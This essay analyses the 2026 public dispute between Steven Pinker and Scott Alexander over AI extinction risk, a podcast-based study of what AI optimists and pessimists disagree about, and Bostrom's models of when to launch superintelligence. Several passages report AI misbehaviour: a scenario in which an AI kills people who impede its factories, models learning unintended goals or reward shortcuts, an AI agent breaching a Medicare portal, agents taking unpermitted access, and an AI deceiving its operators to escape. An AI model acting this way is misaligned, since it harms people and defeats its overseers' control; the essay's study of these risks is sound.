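In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Alexander is a risk advocate who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Pinker was already sceptical of such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Among the AI optimists, he is closest to the normal-technology group, since he accepts that AI has real dangers and wants safeguards against them. The exchange is therefore poor evidence about accelerationists.

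### Two open letters and an essay

On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, with an audience vote and money at stake. He wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in *Quillette*, and listed his arguments against the risk advocates' case. Alexander answered four of them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). On 23 November Pinker published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Four days later he continued the argument on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

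Pinker wrote that the two men agree on almost everything and share a commitment to rationality and to effective altruism, at least in its original form. If they still argue past each other, a general clash of values is unlikely to be the whole reason.

They argued first about whether to hold a debate. Pinker objected that staged debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward quick put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and he did not think it had taught anyone much. Alexander agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had not proposed one for that purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable" and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage. So they agreed on the factual question of whether debates help people find the truth, but disagreed about whether Pinker owed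 anyone a public defence of his conduct.

The argument about insults had a similar structure. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or boosting other people who said, that risk advocates are paranoid, afraid only because they are male, and untrustworthy because of their unconventional lives. Pinker apologised for any accidental offence, but said that he had never publicly criticised Alexander, let alone called him names, and that calling a scenario preposterous attacks an idea rather than a person. Both accounts could be accurate, because Alexander was complaining on behalf of risk advocates and Pinker was denying that he had insulted Alexander.

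However, Pinker has not always separated criticism of ideas from criticism of people. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a comment in which he wrote that the people who worry about AI catastrophe share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He was criticizing people there, though Alexander's letter is much ruder about Pinker. Reading all of Pinker's posts and reposts could settle who said what, but it would not teach the reader anything about AI.

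Rein and Schön observed that people in a controversy also disagree about what they are disagreeing about. Pinker treated this dispute as a discussion between two rationalists about intelligence. Alexander thought it was also about how a famous intellectual should treat people whose warnings he rejects.

### The predictions of 2022

The two had disagreed about AI before. In June 2022 Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued about whether language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 would overcome their failings as developers made them larger. Pinker and Scott Aaronson joined a long email discussion of the same question. Pinker and Marcus were struck mainly by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander and Aaronson by its abilities. Aaronson then published an essay by Pinker on his blog, with his own response. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence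 and superintelligence* (2022) records a further round in July. Its author traces Pinker's view to his research on regular and irregular verbs, which deals with the detailed mechanisms behind a mental ability. A researcher with that background would naturally ask which mechanism is supposed to make a machine superintelligent.

In one of Marcus's examples, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and the model has to say how many there are. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably answer questions like this. Alexander predicted that larger models would, and he says Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered them easily, and an internal OpenAI model slightly more advanced than GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

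Pinker made a similar judgement in 2023, when he doubted that AI would improve exponentially and noted that the AI systems of the day could not work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander reads this as another prediction that progress was about to stop, which is a little unfair, since someone can doubt exponential growth and still expect steady improvement. But AI went from failing the afternoon question to solving Navier–Stokes in under four years, which is far more progress than steady improvement would suggest. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson wrote that events had "already proven many naysayers wrong about AI".

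The argument about trophies was an ordinary disagreement, because both sides understood the question in the same way. Later models showed that Alexander was right, but this did not end the wider dispute. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus still tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, although he thinks AI is already doing harm. Alexander calls Pinker's persistence stubborn. This is partly fair, but the failed prediction was about capability, and a person can be wrong about how capable AI will become without being wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

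### Intelligence

In his reply, Alexander quotes Pinker's first argument in full. Pinker thinks risk advocates treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals, through dull and clever people, to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and however clever it is, it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

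Alexander says his case requires much less than omniscience. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argues that AI will at some point surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no convincing reason why it would stop just below human level.

These positions are compatible. A system could have blind spots, and know nothing about things it cannot observe, while being better than any person at almost every task. Human beings are limited mechanisms too, yet they dominate other species. Alexander's argument does not require an omniscient machine, and a very clever GPT-9 would still have to run experiments.

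Alexander's argument does have a gap, because a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level, as 50, 75, 87.5 and so on never reaches 100. If nobody knows where the ceiling is, it could be below human level or above it. In Go, the ceiling was above human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. But a Go program, like one that proves theorems, does not have to wait for experiments, so Go is weaker evidence about medicine or politics.

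Pinker and Alexander do seem to contradict each other about whether different abilities rise together. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats and across species of primates. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. If abilities rise together, a system that is good at some problems will probably be good at many others, which makes Pinker's point much weaker.

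The comparison between AI models is less conclusive than it looks. Later models have had more computing power and more training of nearly every kind, so almost any two skills will have improved together between GPT-2 and GPT-6. Alexander's best reply is that many of these skills improved even though developers made no special effort to train them.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams separates each of the main claims about imminent superintelligence into a view about where AI is heading and a view about how fast and how far it will go. In his reply on intelligence, Alexander mostly defends the view about direction, while Pinker's point about experiments mainly concerns speed.

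### Goals

Hollis Robbins, a humanities scholar, summarised the later arguments in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In it, Pinker beats Alexander by two and a half points to one. According to Robbins, Alexander believes a machine can acquire goals its builders did not intend, because it generalises wrongly from its training or finds a shortcut to its reward.

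Pinker usually argues against a different idea, that an intelligent tool would develop an alpha male's lust for domination. He mocked it in 2022, and he has long argued that this drive comes from evolution and does not follow from intelligence. In his introduction to the podcast, Shermer asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. A risk advocate can agree with Pinker that it does not and still be just as worried.

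The *AI 2027* passage that Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay shows why. In it, an AI system covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment". The system needs the land for its project and shows no desire for domination. This is the clearest example in the exchange of the two sides answering different questions. Pinker asks whether intelligence by itself makes a machine want power, while Alexander asks whether training reliably gives a machine the goals its developers wanted.

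They come closer to contradicting each other over what happens next. Robbins reports that Pinker sees AI's dependence on chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, because people supply both. Alexander expects people to hand control of that supply to AI. Pinker is plainly right that AI depends on people today, and the *AI 2027* story only works if that dependence ends, since the system has its own factories before it attacks anyone. Whether people would let this happen depends as much on human behaviour as on the machines.

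### The probability of extinction

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The lower figure comes from Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). Pinker remarks that even the lower figure makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

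This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents such a number as a measurement. But Pinker also calls most of the scenarios preposterous, which is a judgement of probability even without a figure. Anyone who thinks nothing useful can be said about how likely extinction is has no basis for calling it very unlikely.

The two men may also be estimating different things. Pinker's comment was about particular scenarios, beginning with the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander's number covers every way AI might kill everyone. Suppose there are ten such ways, each with a 2% chance, and no two can happen together. Each is far-fetched, but the total is 20%, Alexander's lower figure.

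Pinker's 2023 comment suggests why he would reject this sum. He described the case for AI catastrophe as a chain of abstract reasoning that adds one dubious assumption after another. Each assumption added to a chain lowers the total probability of catastrophe, whereas each separate route raises it. Pinker and Alexander could narrow their disagreement by listing the routes and checking which assumptions the routes have in common.

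A survey of experts probably wouldn't help much. Alexander cites one from 2024 in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is a broader category than extinction alone. The result shows that many researchers share Alexander's worry, but someone who thinks these estimates are moods can reply that the survey only shows the mood is common. Here the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, which is the most telling sign of a frame conflict.

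Waiting would not settle the matter quickly either. Pinker notes that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that it was about six weeks away when he wrote. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 must refer to an earlier stage of the story. Suppose everyone is still alive in 2031. Someone who had given even odds to two views, that the risk by then was 25% and that there was no risk, should still think the 25% view has about a 43% chance of being right. (Survival was certain on one view and 75% likely on the other, and 0.75 divided by 1.75 is about 0.43.) Pinker would probably see survival as vindication, but Alexander could truthfully say that he had always thought it the more likely outcome.

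### The effects of alarm

Pinker's open letter is subtitled "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive." Marcus and Korman go further. Marcus thinks constant attention to the end of the world has already made things worse. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He treats it as a mundane danger, which AI companies have made worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". A risk advocate could accept every detail of the breach and take it as further evidence that companies cannot control their agents.

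Nine days after his reply to Pinker, Alexander answered a related accusation, that AI companies talk of extinction to promote their products, distract people from present harms or win favourable regulation. He pointed out that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still direct money and attention to the wrong place.

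Alexander agrees that some kinds of alarm can be a mistake. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alexander's opposition to campaigners who focus on "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. Alexander supports advocacy for a global pause but thinks too many people are insisting too loudly that developers should simply stop. Mowshowitz, also a risk advocate, disagrees and thinks it obviously works when people leave the leading companies and raise the alarm.

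Risk advocates disagree among themselves about this, so at least part of the dispute is an ordinary question of cause and effect. It is harder to agree on what counts as success. A campaign might draw attention away from insecure software and also make extinction slightly less likely. Marcus could call that campaign harmful and Alexander could call it worthwhile, even if they agreed on its effects.

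### Do they agree about policy?

Still in Rand's voice, Robbins writes that despite the insults, both men think AI is dangerous, want regulation and reject a ban, so they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

She is right about the danger, which Pinker's subtitle concedes, and about regulation, though Pinker and Alexander want different kinds. The safeguards she attributes to Pinker include liability and payment for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability deters companies by making them pay after something has gone wrong. That suits the accidents Pinker has in mind, which leave someone to sue and someone to pay, but it is much less use against the extinction Alexander has in mind. A limit on computing power makes sense against extinction because it applies before anyone builds the dangerous system, but it would be an expensive precaution against accidents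 that a court could put right.

The claim about a ban is too simple, at least for Alexander. Later in the same piece, Robbins writes that Alexander sees two futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds. Mowshowitz confirms that he supports advocacy for a global pause. Alexander would evidently prefer to avoid a permanent ban, but he keeps it as a fallback in case research fails. The two could support some of the same laws for now, but their agreement would be harder to maintain if alignment research went badly.

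### What could settle parts of the exchange

Several of the arguments contain a narrower question that both men would have to answer in the same terms. The table lists that question for each of these arguments, with a possible way to investigate it.

| Argument | Shared question | Possible test | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | Do a model's abilities rise together? | Train a model on one narrow skill and measure its other skills before and after | Whether greater ability leads to harm |
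| **Goals** | Do AI agents seek control that nobody asked them to seek? | Give agents harmless tasks that extra access would make easier, and count how often they take it without permission | Whether stronger systems would behave in the same way |
| **Dependence on people** | Will people let AI run the supply of chips and electricity? | Track how long factories and power stations can operate without human staff | Whether AI would use that position against people |
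| **Probability** | Does extinction require many failures together, or any one of several? | Have both men write out the routes and estimate each step | Whether estimates for an unprecedented event mean anything |
| **Alarm** | Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms? | Show the warnings to a random half of a group, then ask everyone about rules for present harms | Which harms deserve priority |

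Bets might help with some of these disputes, and both Alexander and Pinker like them. Alexander wanted to bet money on the debate, and Pinker replied that bets should be about predictions people can check. The trophies example could be checked, but it changed little because losing the argument about arithmetic did not commit Pinker to any conclusion about danger. A more useful bet would require each man to say beforehand which of his wider conclusions he would give up if he lost.

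Alexander and Pinker disagree about the suffering of machines. According to Robbins, Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside an AI model and compares people who dismiss it to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthesia. Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". A bet could not settle this argument, because they could agree on every measurement of the model and still disagree about whether it feels anything and what people would owe it if it did.

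## Do the two sides disagree about facts, forecasts or values?

A different pair from Pinker and Alexander might have argued about different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the usual source of disagreement by comparing arguments from hundreds of conversations on one podcast. They wanted a diagnosis that people could act on, because evidence can narrow a dispute about facts, causes or forecasts, while a dispute about values usually has to be settled by bargaining.

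### From conversations to premises

Koçak and colleagues used 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which consists of long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. The episodes came out between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each summary into conclusions and their supporting premises. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Every premise had to belong to one of five types.

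| Type of premise | What it states | Example from the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| **Current fact** | What is or was the case | Formal verification of software never reaches 100% certainty |
| **Forecast** | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| **Causal claim** | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation, as a spam filter blocks spam |
| **Definition** | What a term covers | True connection means feeling deeply understood |
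| **Value** | What is good or bad | Replacing human contact with AI in dating is undesirable |

Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. The models also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left out. For example, someone who says that safe superintelligence would require software with no bugs for a hundred years is assuming that nobody has ever managed this. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise.

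The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one, even if the two speakers had never met, and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they searched for divergences, points on which the two arguments make incompatible claims. A root divergence does not depend on any other, while a derivative one would disappear if the speakers settled a root. For example, two people may disagree about whether to drive across a bridge only because they disagree about whether it will hold.

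Two doctoral students checked the first stage of this work. They extracted arguments from 30 summaries by hand and then read the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they reviewed newer output. Both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation, and neither found anything invented.

This is good evidence that the models can find an argument in a summary. It is much weaker evidence of how well they perform the later stages, in which they identify what two speakers disagree about and whether they disagree about a fact or a value. The main evidence for those stages is that the models tended to agree with each other. On existential risk, when DeepSeek and Claude both found a conflict, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time.

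### What the disagreement over existential risk is about

The podcast yielded 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which Koçak and colleagues define broadly to include outcomes such as permanent authoritarian control as well as human extinction. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and removed pairs in which both arguments came from the same person, which left 9,182. The models classified the conclusions as truly conflicting in 7,526 of these pairs (82%), compared with 37% of pairs about AI's effect on jobs and 26% of pairs about its effect on personal relationships.

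The 82% figure is evidence against the idea that the two sides talk past each other, at least about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. If they were answering different questions, most of their conclusions would be compatible. The figure may be too high, because Koçak and colleagues designed this stage to miss as few disagreements as possible.

The next table compares what the two sides disagree about with what they talk about. If speakers were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two columns would match.

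| Type | Share of root divergences | Share of all premises (base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal claims** | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| **Forecasts** | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| **Current facts** | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| **Values** | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| **Definitions** | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the root divergences but less than 40% of the premises. Speakers mention current facts constantly, by contrast, but seldom dispute them. This fits the first sign of a frame conflict, that shared facts support opposite conclusions, but it fits an ordinary disagreement about the future equally well.

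Values account for about one in nine root divergences, fewer than their share of the premises would predict. This shortfall is unlikely to be an accident of which conclusions were sampled. Each conclusion appears in about a hundred pairs, so Koçak and colleagues resampled the conclusions 2,000 times to allow for the overlap. The 95% interval for the shortfall was 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

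The study's main example pairs the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. According to Koçak and colleagues, both men consider human extinction unacceptable and mostly agree about current facts. The researchers used models to identify seven divergences between the two men, three of which were root divergences.

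The two sides disagree partly because they make different forecasts about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun expects developers to start with a system as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they build smarter ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep learning, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.

The disagreement also comes from different beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun thinks that many developers will build AI at the same time, so if some systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. Yampolskiy replies that this cannot help with an existential risk, because there is no second chance.

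The models classified the remaining root as a disagreement about current facts. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy says this history does not apply to mistakes nobody can recover from. Both could accept every event in that history, because they disagree about whether it is the right reference class for AI, which historical evidence alone cannot settle.

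The other four disagreements follow from the forecast. They concern whether gradual guardrails can ensure safety, whether developers can make obedience reliable, whether better systems are also safer, and which analogy fits. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining its design over decades, while Yampolskiy compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

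The example also shows why the 82% may be too high, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could both be right. Air travel is manageable even though nobody can guarantee that no plane will ever crash. Yampolskiy would probably answer that extinction is different, since anything short of a guarantee will eventually fail, and a single failure could not be undone. If so, part of their disagreement is about how much safety is enough, which depends on values as well as on the technology.

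### The debate about AI companions

Koçak and colleagues found a different kind of argument about personal relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot Replika, said on the podcast that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better immediately. She concluded that conversational AI could become the most scalable way to improve people's emotional lives. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worries about AI's growing presence in relationships because he thinks real human contact is preferable.

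Huberman does not dispute Kuyda's measurements. He could accept that every user feels less lonely and still think those users have lost something. All three divergences the models found between the two concern values, so a larger trial of Replika would not narrow their disagreement.

The wider debate about relationships shows the same pattern, but less clearly. Values made up 33.4% of divergences, compared with 25.6% of premises. With only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, this difference could easily be due to chance. Causal claims were still the largest category. Even so, the Kuyda–Huberman comparison shows that the method can detect a disagreement about values when speakers come close to stating one.

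### Do values matter so little?

A text-based method could miss disagreements about values, because people often leave their values unstated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts outright but left 42.5% of their value premises implicit.

Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated values and include them in the comparison, as they did with one of Huberman's. They add that an adversarial collaboration run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which opponents had months to bring out hidden values, also traced the dispute to causal models and forecasts.

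The first reply is only partly convincing, because the models add a premise only if the argument needs it. The conclusion that AI risk is overstated does not require a view about how much future generations matter, so a speaker could hold strong views on that question and never have a reason to reveal them. The second reply is good evidence that people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is for reasons other than morality, but it does not show that they would agree about what to do if they thought it equally likely.

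The choice of topic strengthens this doubt. Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of conclusions about existential risk, most of which are claims about how dangerous AI is. They put regulation under a separate topic, with 157 conclusions, and did not compare those. Going from a level of danger to a law requires a value judgement, the step that Schön called the normative leap, so values should appear more often in disagreements about regulation. The researchers could check this by applying the same method to material they already have.

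The claim that values are unusually rare also holds only for root divergences. Among all divergences over existential risk, values account for 16.1%, close to their base rate of 16.6%. The models evidently classified many disagreements about values as consequences of other disagreements, and judged that they would disappear if the speakers agreed about the risk. That may be right, but it is the language models' judgement of what people would think in a situation they have never been in. An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* said the debate over existential risk involved no significant disagreement on moral values. The newer figures support only the weaker claim that values are not the main source of disagreement.

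The sample is also narrow. Many of Fridman's guests build or study technology, and he has a technical background, so the conversations turn to how things work. Religious leaders, trade unionists or legislators might argue about AI differently.

A harder problem is that some disagreements fit none of the five types. Marc Andreessen said on the podcast that arguments for existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore closer to religion than science. Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models classified their dispute over testability as one about current facts. Koçak and colleagues comment that it is partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence", which is the third sign of a frame conflict. They acknowledge that their scheme does not separate this kind of dispute from the others. When they had to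 classify a few similar cases by hand, they counted them as disagreements about values.

Schön and Rein might also accept the numbers but deny that they count against frames. A frame may influence people mainly by making one causal model seem obvious. The models treated LeCun's turbojet and Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine as derived from the disagreement about the forecast, on the grounds that agreement about the forecast would end the argument over analogies. Schön would suspect that the analogy shapes the forecast. Someone who already sees AI as a kind of jet engine will expect gradual improvement, because that is how jet engines developed.

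The study cannot show which came first. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse the reasons people express, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. But if we defend the frame theory by saying that any disagreement about causes could be a hidden frame conflict, no result of this kind could be evidence against it.

### If both sides agreed on the probabilities

Even if the two sides agreed on every fact and forecast, their values might still lead them to disagree about whether to pause AI development for ten years. A rough calculation can illustrate where values would still matter. Its inputs are invented, and it counts only people now alive.

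If 60 million people die each year and advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, a ten-year pause would lead to 60 million × 0.5 × 10 = 300 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation. To save as many lives as it loses, the pause would therefore have to lower that probability by 300 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 3.7 percentage points.

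Whether a pause could achieve that depends partly on the starting risk. Someone who puts it at 2% should reject the pause even if it would eliminate the risk. At 5%, the pause would have to remove almost three quarters of the risk. At 20%, Alexander's lower figure, it would have to remove a little less than a fifth, and at Kokotajlo's 80%, only about a twentieth. Most of the argument about pausing could therefore be about forecasts, as Koçak and colleagues' results suggest.

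The break-even point also moves when the other inputs change. Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Break-even cut in extinction risk | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3.7 points | |
| **AI prevents a tenth of deaths** | 0.7 points | Factual |
| **AI prevents nine tenths of deaths** | 6.6 points | Factual |
| **The pause lasts one year** | 0.4 points | Factual, if a planned pause might overrun |
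| **The pause lasts twenty years** | 7.3 points | Factual, if a planned pause might overrun |
| **100 billion future people count equally** | 0.3 points | Moral |
| **100 billion future people count for a hundredth as much** | 3.3 points | Moral |
| **A death caused by AI is ten times as bad as a death that AI could have prevented** | 0.4 points | Moral |
| **Years of life count instead of lives** | 0.9 points | Both |

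The row on years of life is based on the assumption that a person saved from disease gains ten years on average and that each person would lose forty to extinction. Choosing whether to count lives or years is a moral judgment, but the number of years a patient would gain is a factual question. If AI cured ageing, everyone would stand to gain the same long life, and the answer would return to about 3.7 points.

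Now suppose both sides agree on every fact and forecast, including that a ten-year pause would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who counts only living people should oppose the pause, because it would lead to 300 million deaths and save 82 million lives in expectation. Someone who also counts 100 billion future people equally should support it, because it would save more than a billion.

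Such a disagreement can arise only if the pause would lower the risk by between 0 and 3.7 percentage points. If it would lower the risk by more than that, both people should support it, and if it would not lower the risk, both should oppose it. Yudkowsky's estimates are far above this range and Pinker's are near the bottom of it, so the difference in estimates is enough to explain why they disagree. Values matter most among people who think a pause would lower the risk by a percentage point or two.

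Some people would reject the calculation because it adds up lives but leaves out who imposed the risk and whether anyone agreed to it. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who accepts it, but not on a stranger who hasn't, however good the odds. Bengio's view that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable makes more sense as a principle of this sort than as an estimate. Andreessen's view that slowing AI is a form of murder implies that there is little difference between killing people and failing to save them, so more accurate probabilities would not reconcile his position with Bengio's.

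### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for both caution and speed, starting from different assumptions about whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he calculated that every second of delay in settling the group of galaxies around our own loses more than ten trillion potential lives, even if everyone there had an ordinary biological body.

Bostrom argued that safety matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million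 years, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

That conclusion depends on the view that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, but the absence of people who would never have been born is not a further loss. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that someone with this view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today will benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against deaths from old age.

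Bostrom returned to this case more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), where he counts only existing people. He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

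This number is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The higher number also comes from comparing having AI now with never having it, which few people who want a pause support. The 3.7-point calculation compares having AI now with having it ten years later.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when society should accept some existential risk in return for faster economic growth, and he reaches a similar conclusion about the importance of longer lives. Cautious people will accept little risk for more consumption, because extra goods matter less and less to someone who already has plenty. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, quotes Jones as saying that halving mortality raises the existential risk people would accept from 4% to 25% or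 more. The effect of AI on mortality is a factual question, so an answer to it could greatly change how much risk people would accept without changing their values.

### How long should the world wait?

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but some people die who might have lived to benefit. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death before superintelligence (1 in 40), *m*₁ the annual risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the probability of catastrophe. In the basic model, it is worth waiting until that probability falls to

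(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the probability falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19%. A planner who begins with a 50% chance of catastrophe should wait about nine years and then launch, even though the launch would still have almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If research reduced the probability by only 1% a year, the formula would give 69%, and the same planner should launch immediately, because people would die during the wait and the risk would fall very little.

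A second planner could accept the same 50% risk, falling by a tenth each year, but want as many happy lives as possible over a future of a billion years. Waiting a year loses only about a billionth of that future. If nothing else threatened humanity, this planner would wait about 170 years, until the risk had fallen to roughly one in 100 million. The difference between nine years and 170 is due entirely to values.

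Facts can narrow this gap considerably. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them. The second planner would wait only about 38 years and launch at a risk of about 1%. So how dangerous the world is without AI matters even to people who care mainly about the distant future.

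Values also affect the preferred launch date among people who count only the living. A planner who discounts future years of life by 3% a year should wait about eleven years instead of nine, because the long life that AI might bring is worth less. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving them extra weight favours an earlier launch. The belief that life beyond about seventy adds little favours a later launch, because the old would then gain little while the young would risk a great deal. Bostrom thinks this belief mostly reflects the poor health of old age, which superintelligence might cure.

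He does not draw a firm policy from this, but his rough advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly once it ends. The pause could also become a permanent ban. These are all forecasts, and a risk advocate and an accelerationist could investigate them together even if they disagreed about how much future people matter.

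One critic on the online forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a general case for acceleration, although it leaves out most of the relevant moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper examines one moral stance in isolation, without claiming that the stance is correct.

### The case against counting the far future

Some accelerationists argue that even people who care about future generations should reject the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, because nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years. Economists still disagree about what a housing law will do over twenty years, and no government would enter a disastrous war because of calculated benefits in the distant future. On this view, the lives that faster medical progress could save are the only consequences large and predictable enough to guide a decision.

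This is a good objection to most claims about the distant future, but extinction is an unusual case. Although it is hard to know how a housing law will affect people in a million years, we know there will be no people then if humanity dies out. The objection is stronger against a pause, which matters in the very long run only if it changes the eventual outcome. If a pause only postpones extinction by ten years, humanity gains those ten years but the distant future stays the same.

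Accelerationists also point out that an asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity might survive, build a civilisation of their own and spread through the galaxy. Killing 8.2 billion people would still be a monstrous crime, but in that case the loss would not include the whole future of intelligent life. It would then be reasonable to weigh those deaths directly against the deaths that faster progress could prevent, as the 3.7-point calculation does.

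The reply depends on what the surviving machines would be like. If they had no experiences, nothing would be good or bad for them, however many there were, and the loss would be as great as in Bostrom's original argument. If they had rich and happy lives, someone who cares impartially about all minds might regret how they came to power but not consider the future lost. Many people would reject even that future because they want human beings in it. Alexander and Pinker's quarrel over machine suffering is therefore also relevant to extinction, though neither applied it to that question.

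These moral views do not correspond neatly to the two camps. A risk advocate can ignore future generations and still support a pause. An accelerationist who looks forward to trillions of machine minds cares more about the distant future than most risk advocates do. So if forecasts converged, the remaining disagreement about values might divide people differently than the debate does today.

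## Is frame conflict the best explanation?

Frame conflict explains part of the AI dispute, but simpler explanations may account for much of the same disagreement. People may believe what they profit from believing or what their friends believe, or they may have different expectations about an uncertain future. The dispute may also have more than two sides, in which case any account of "both sides" misdescribes it.

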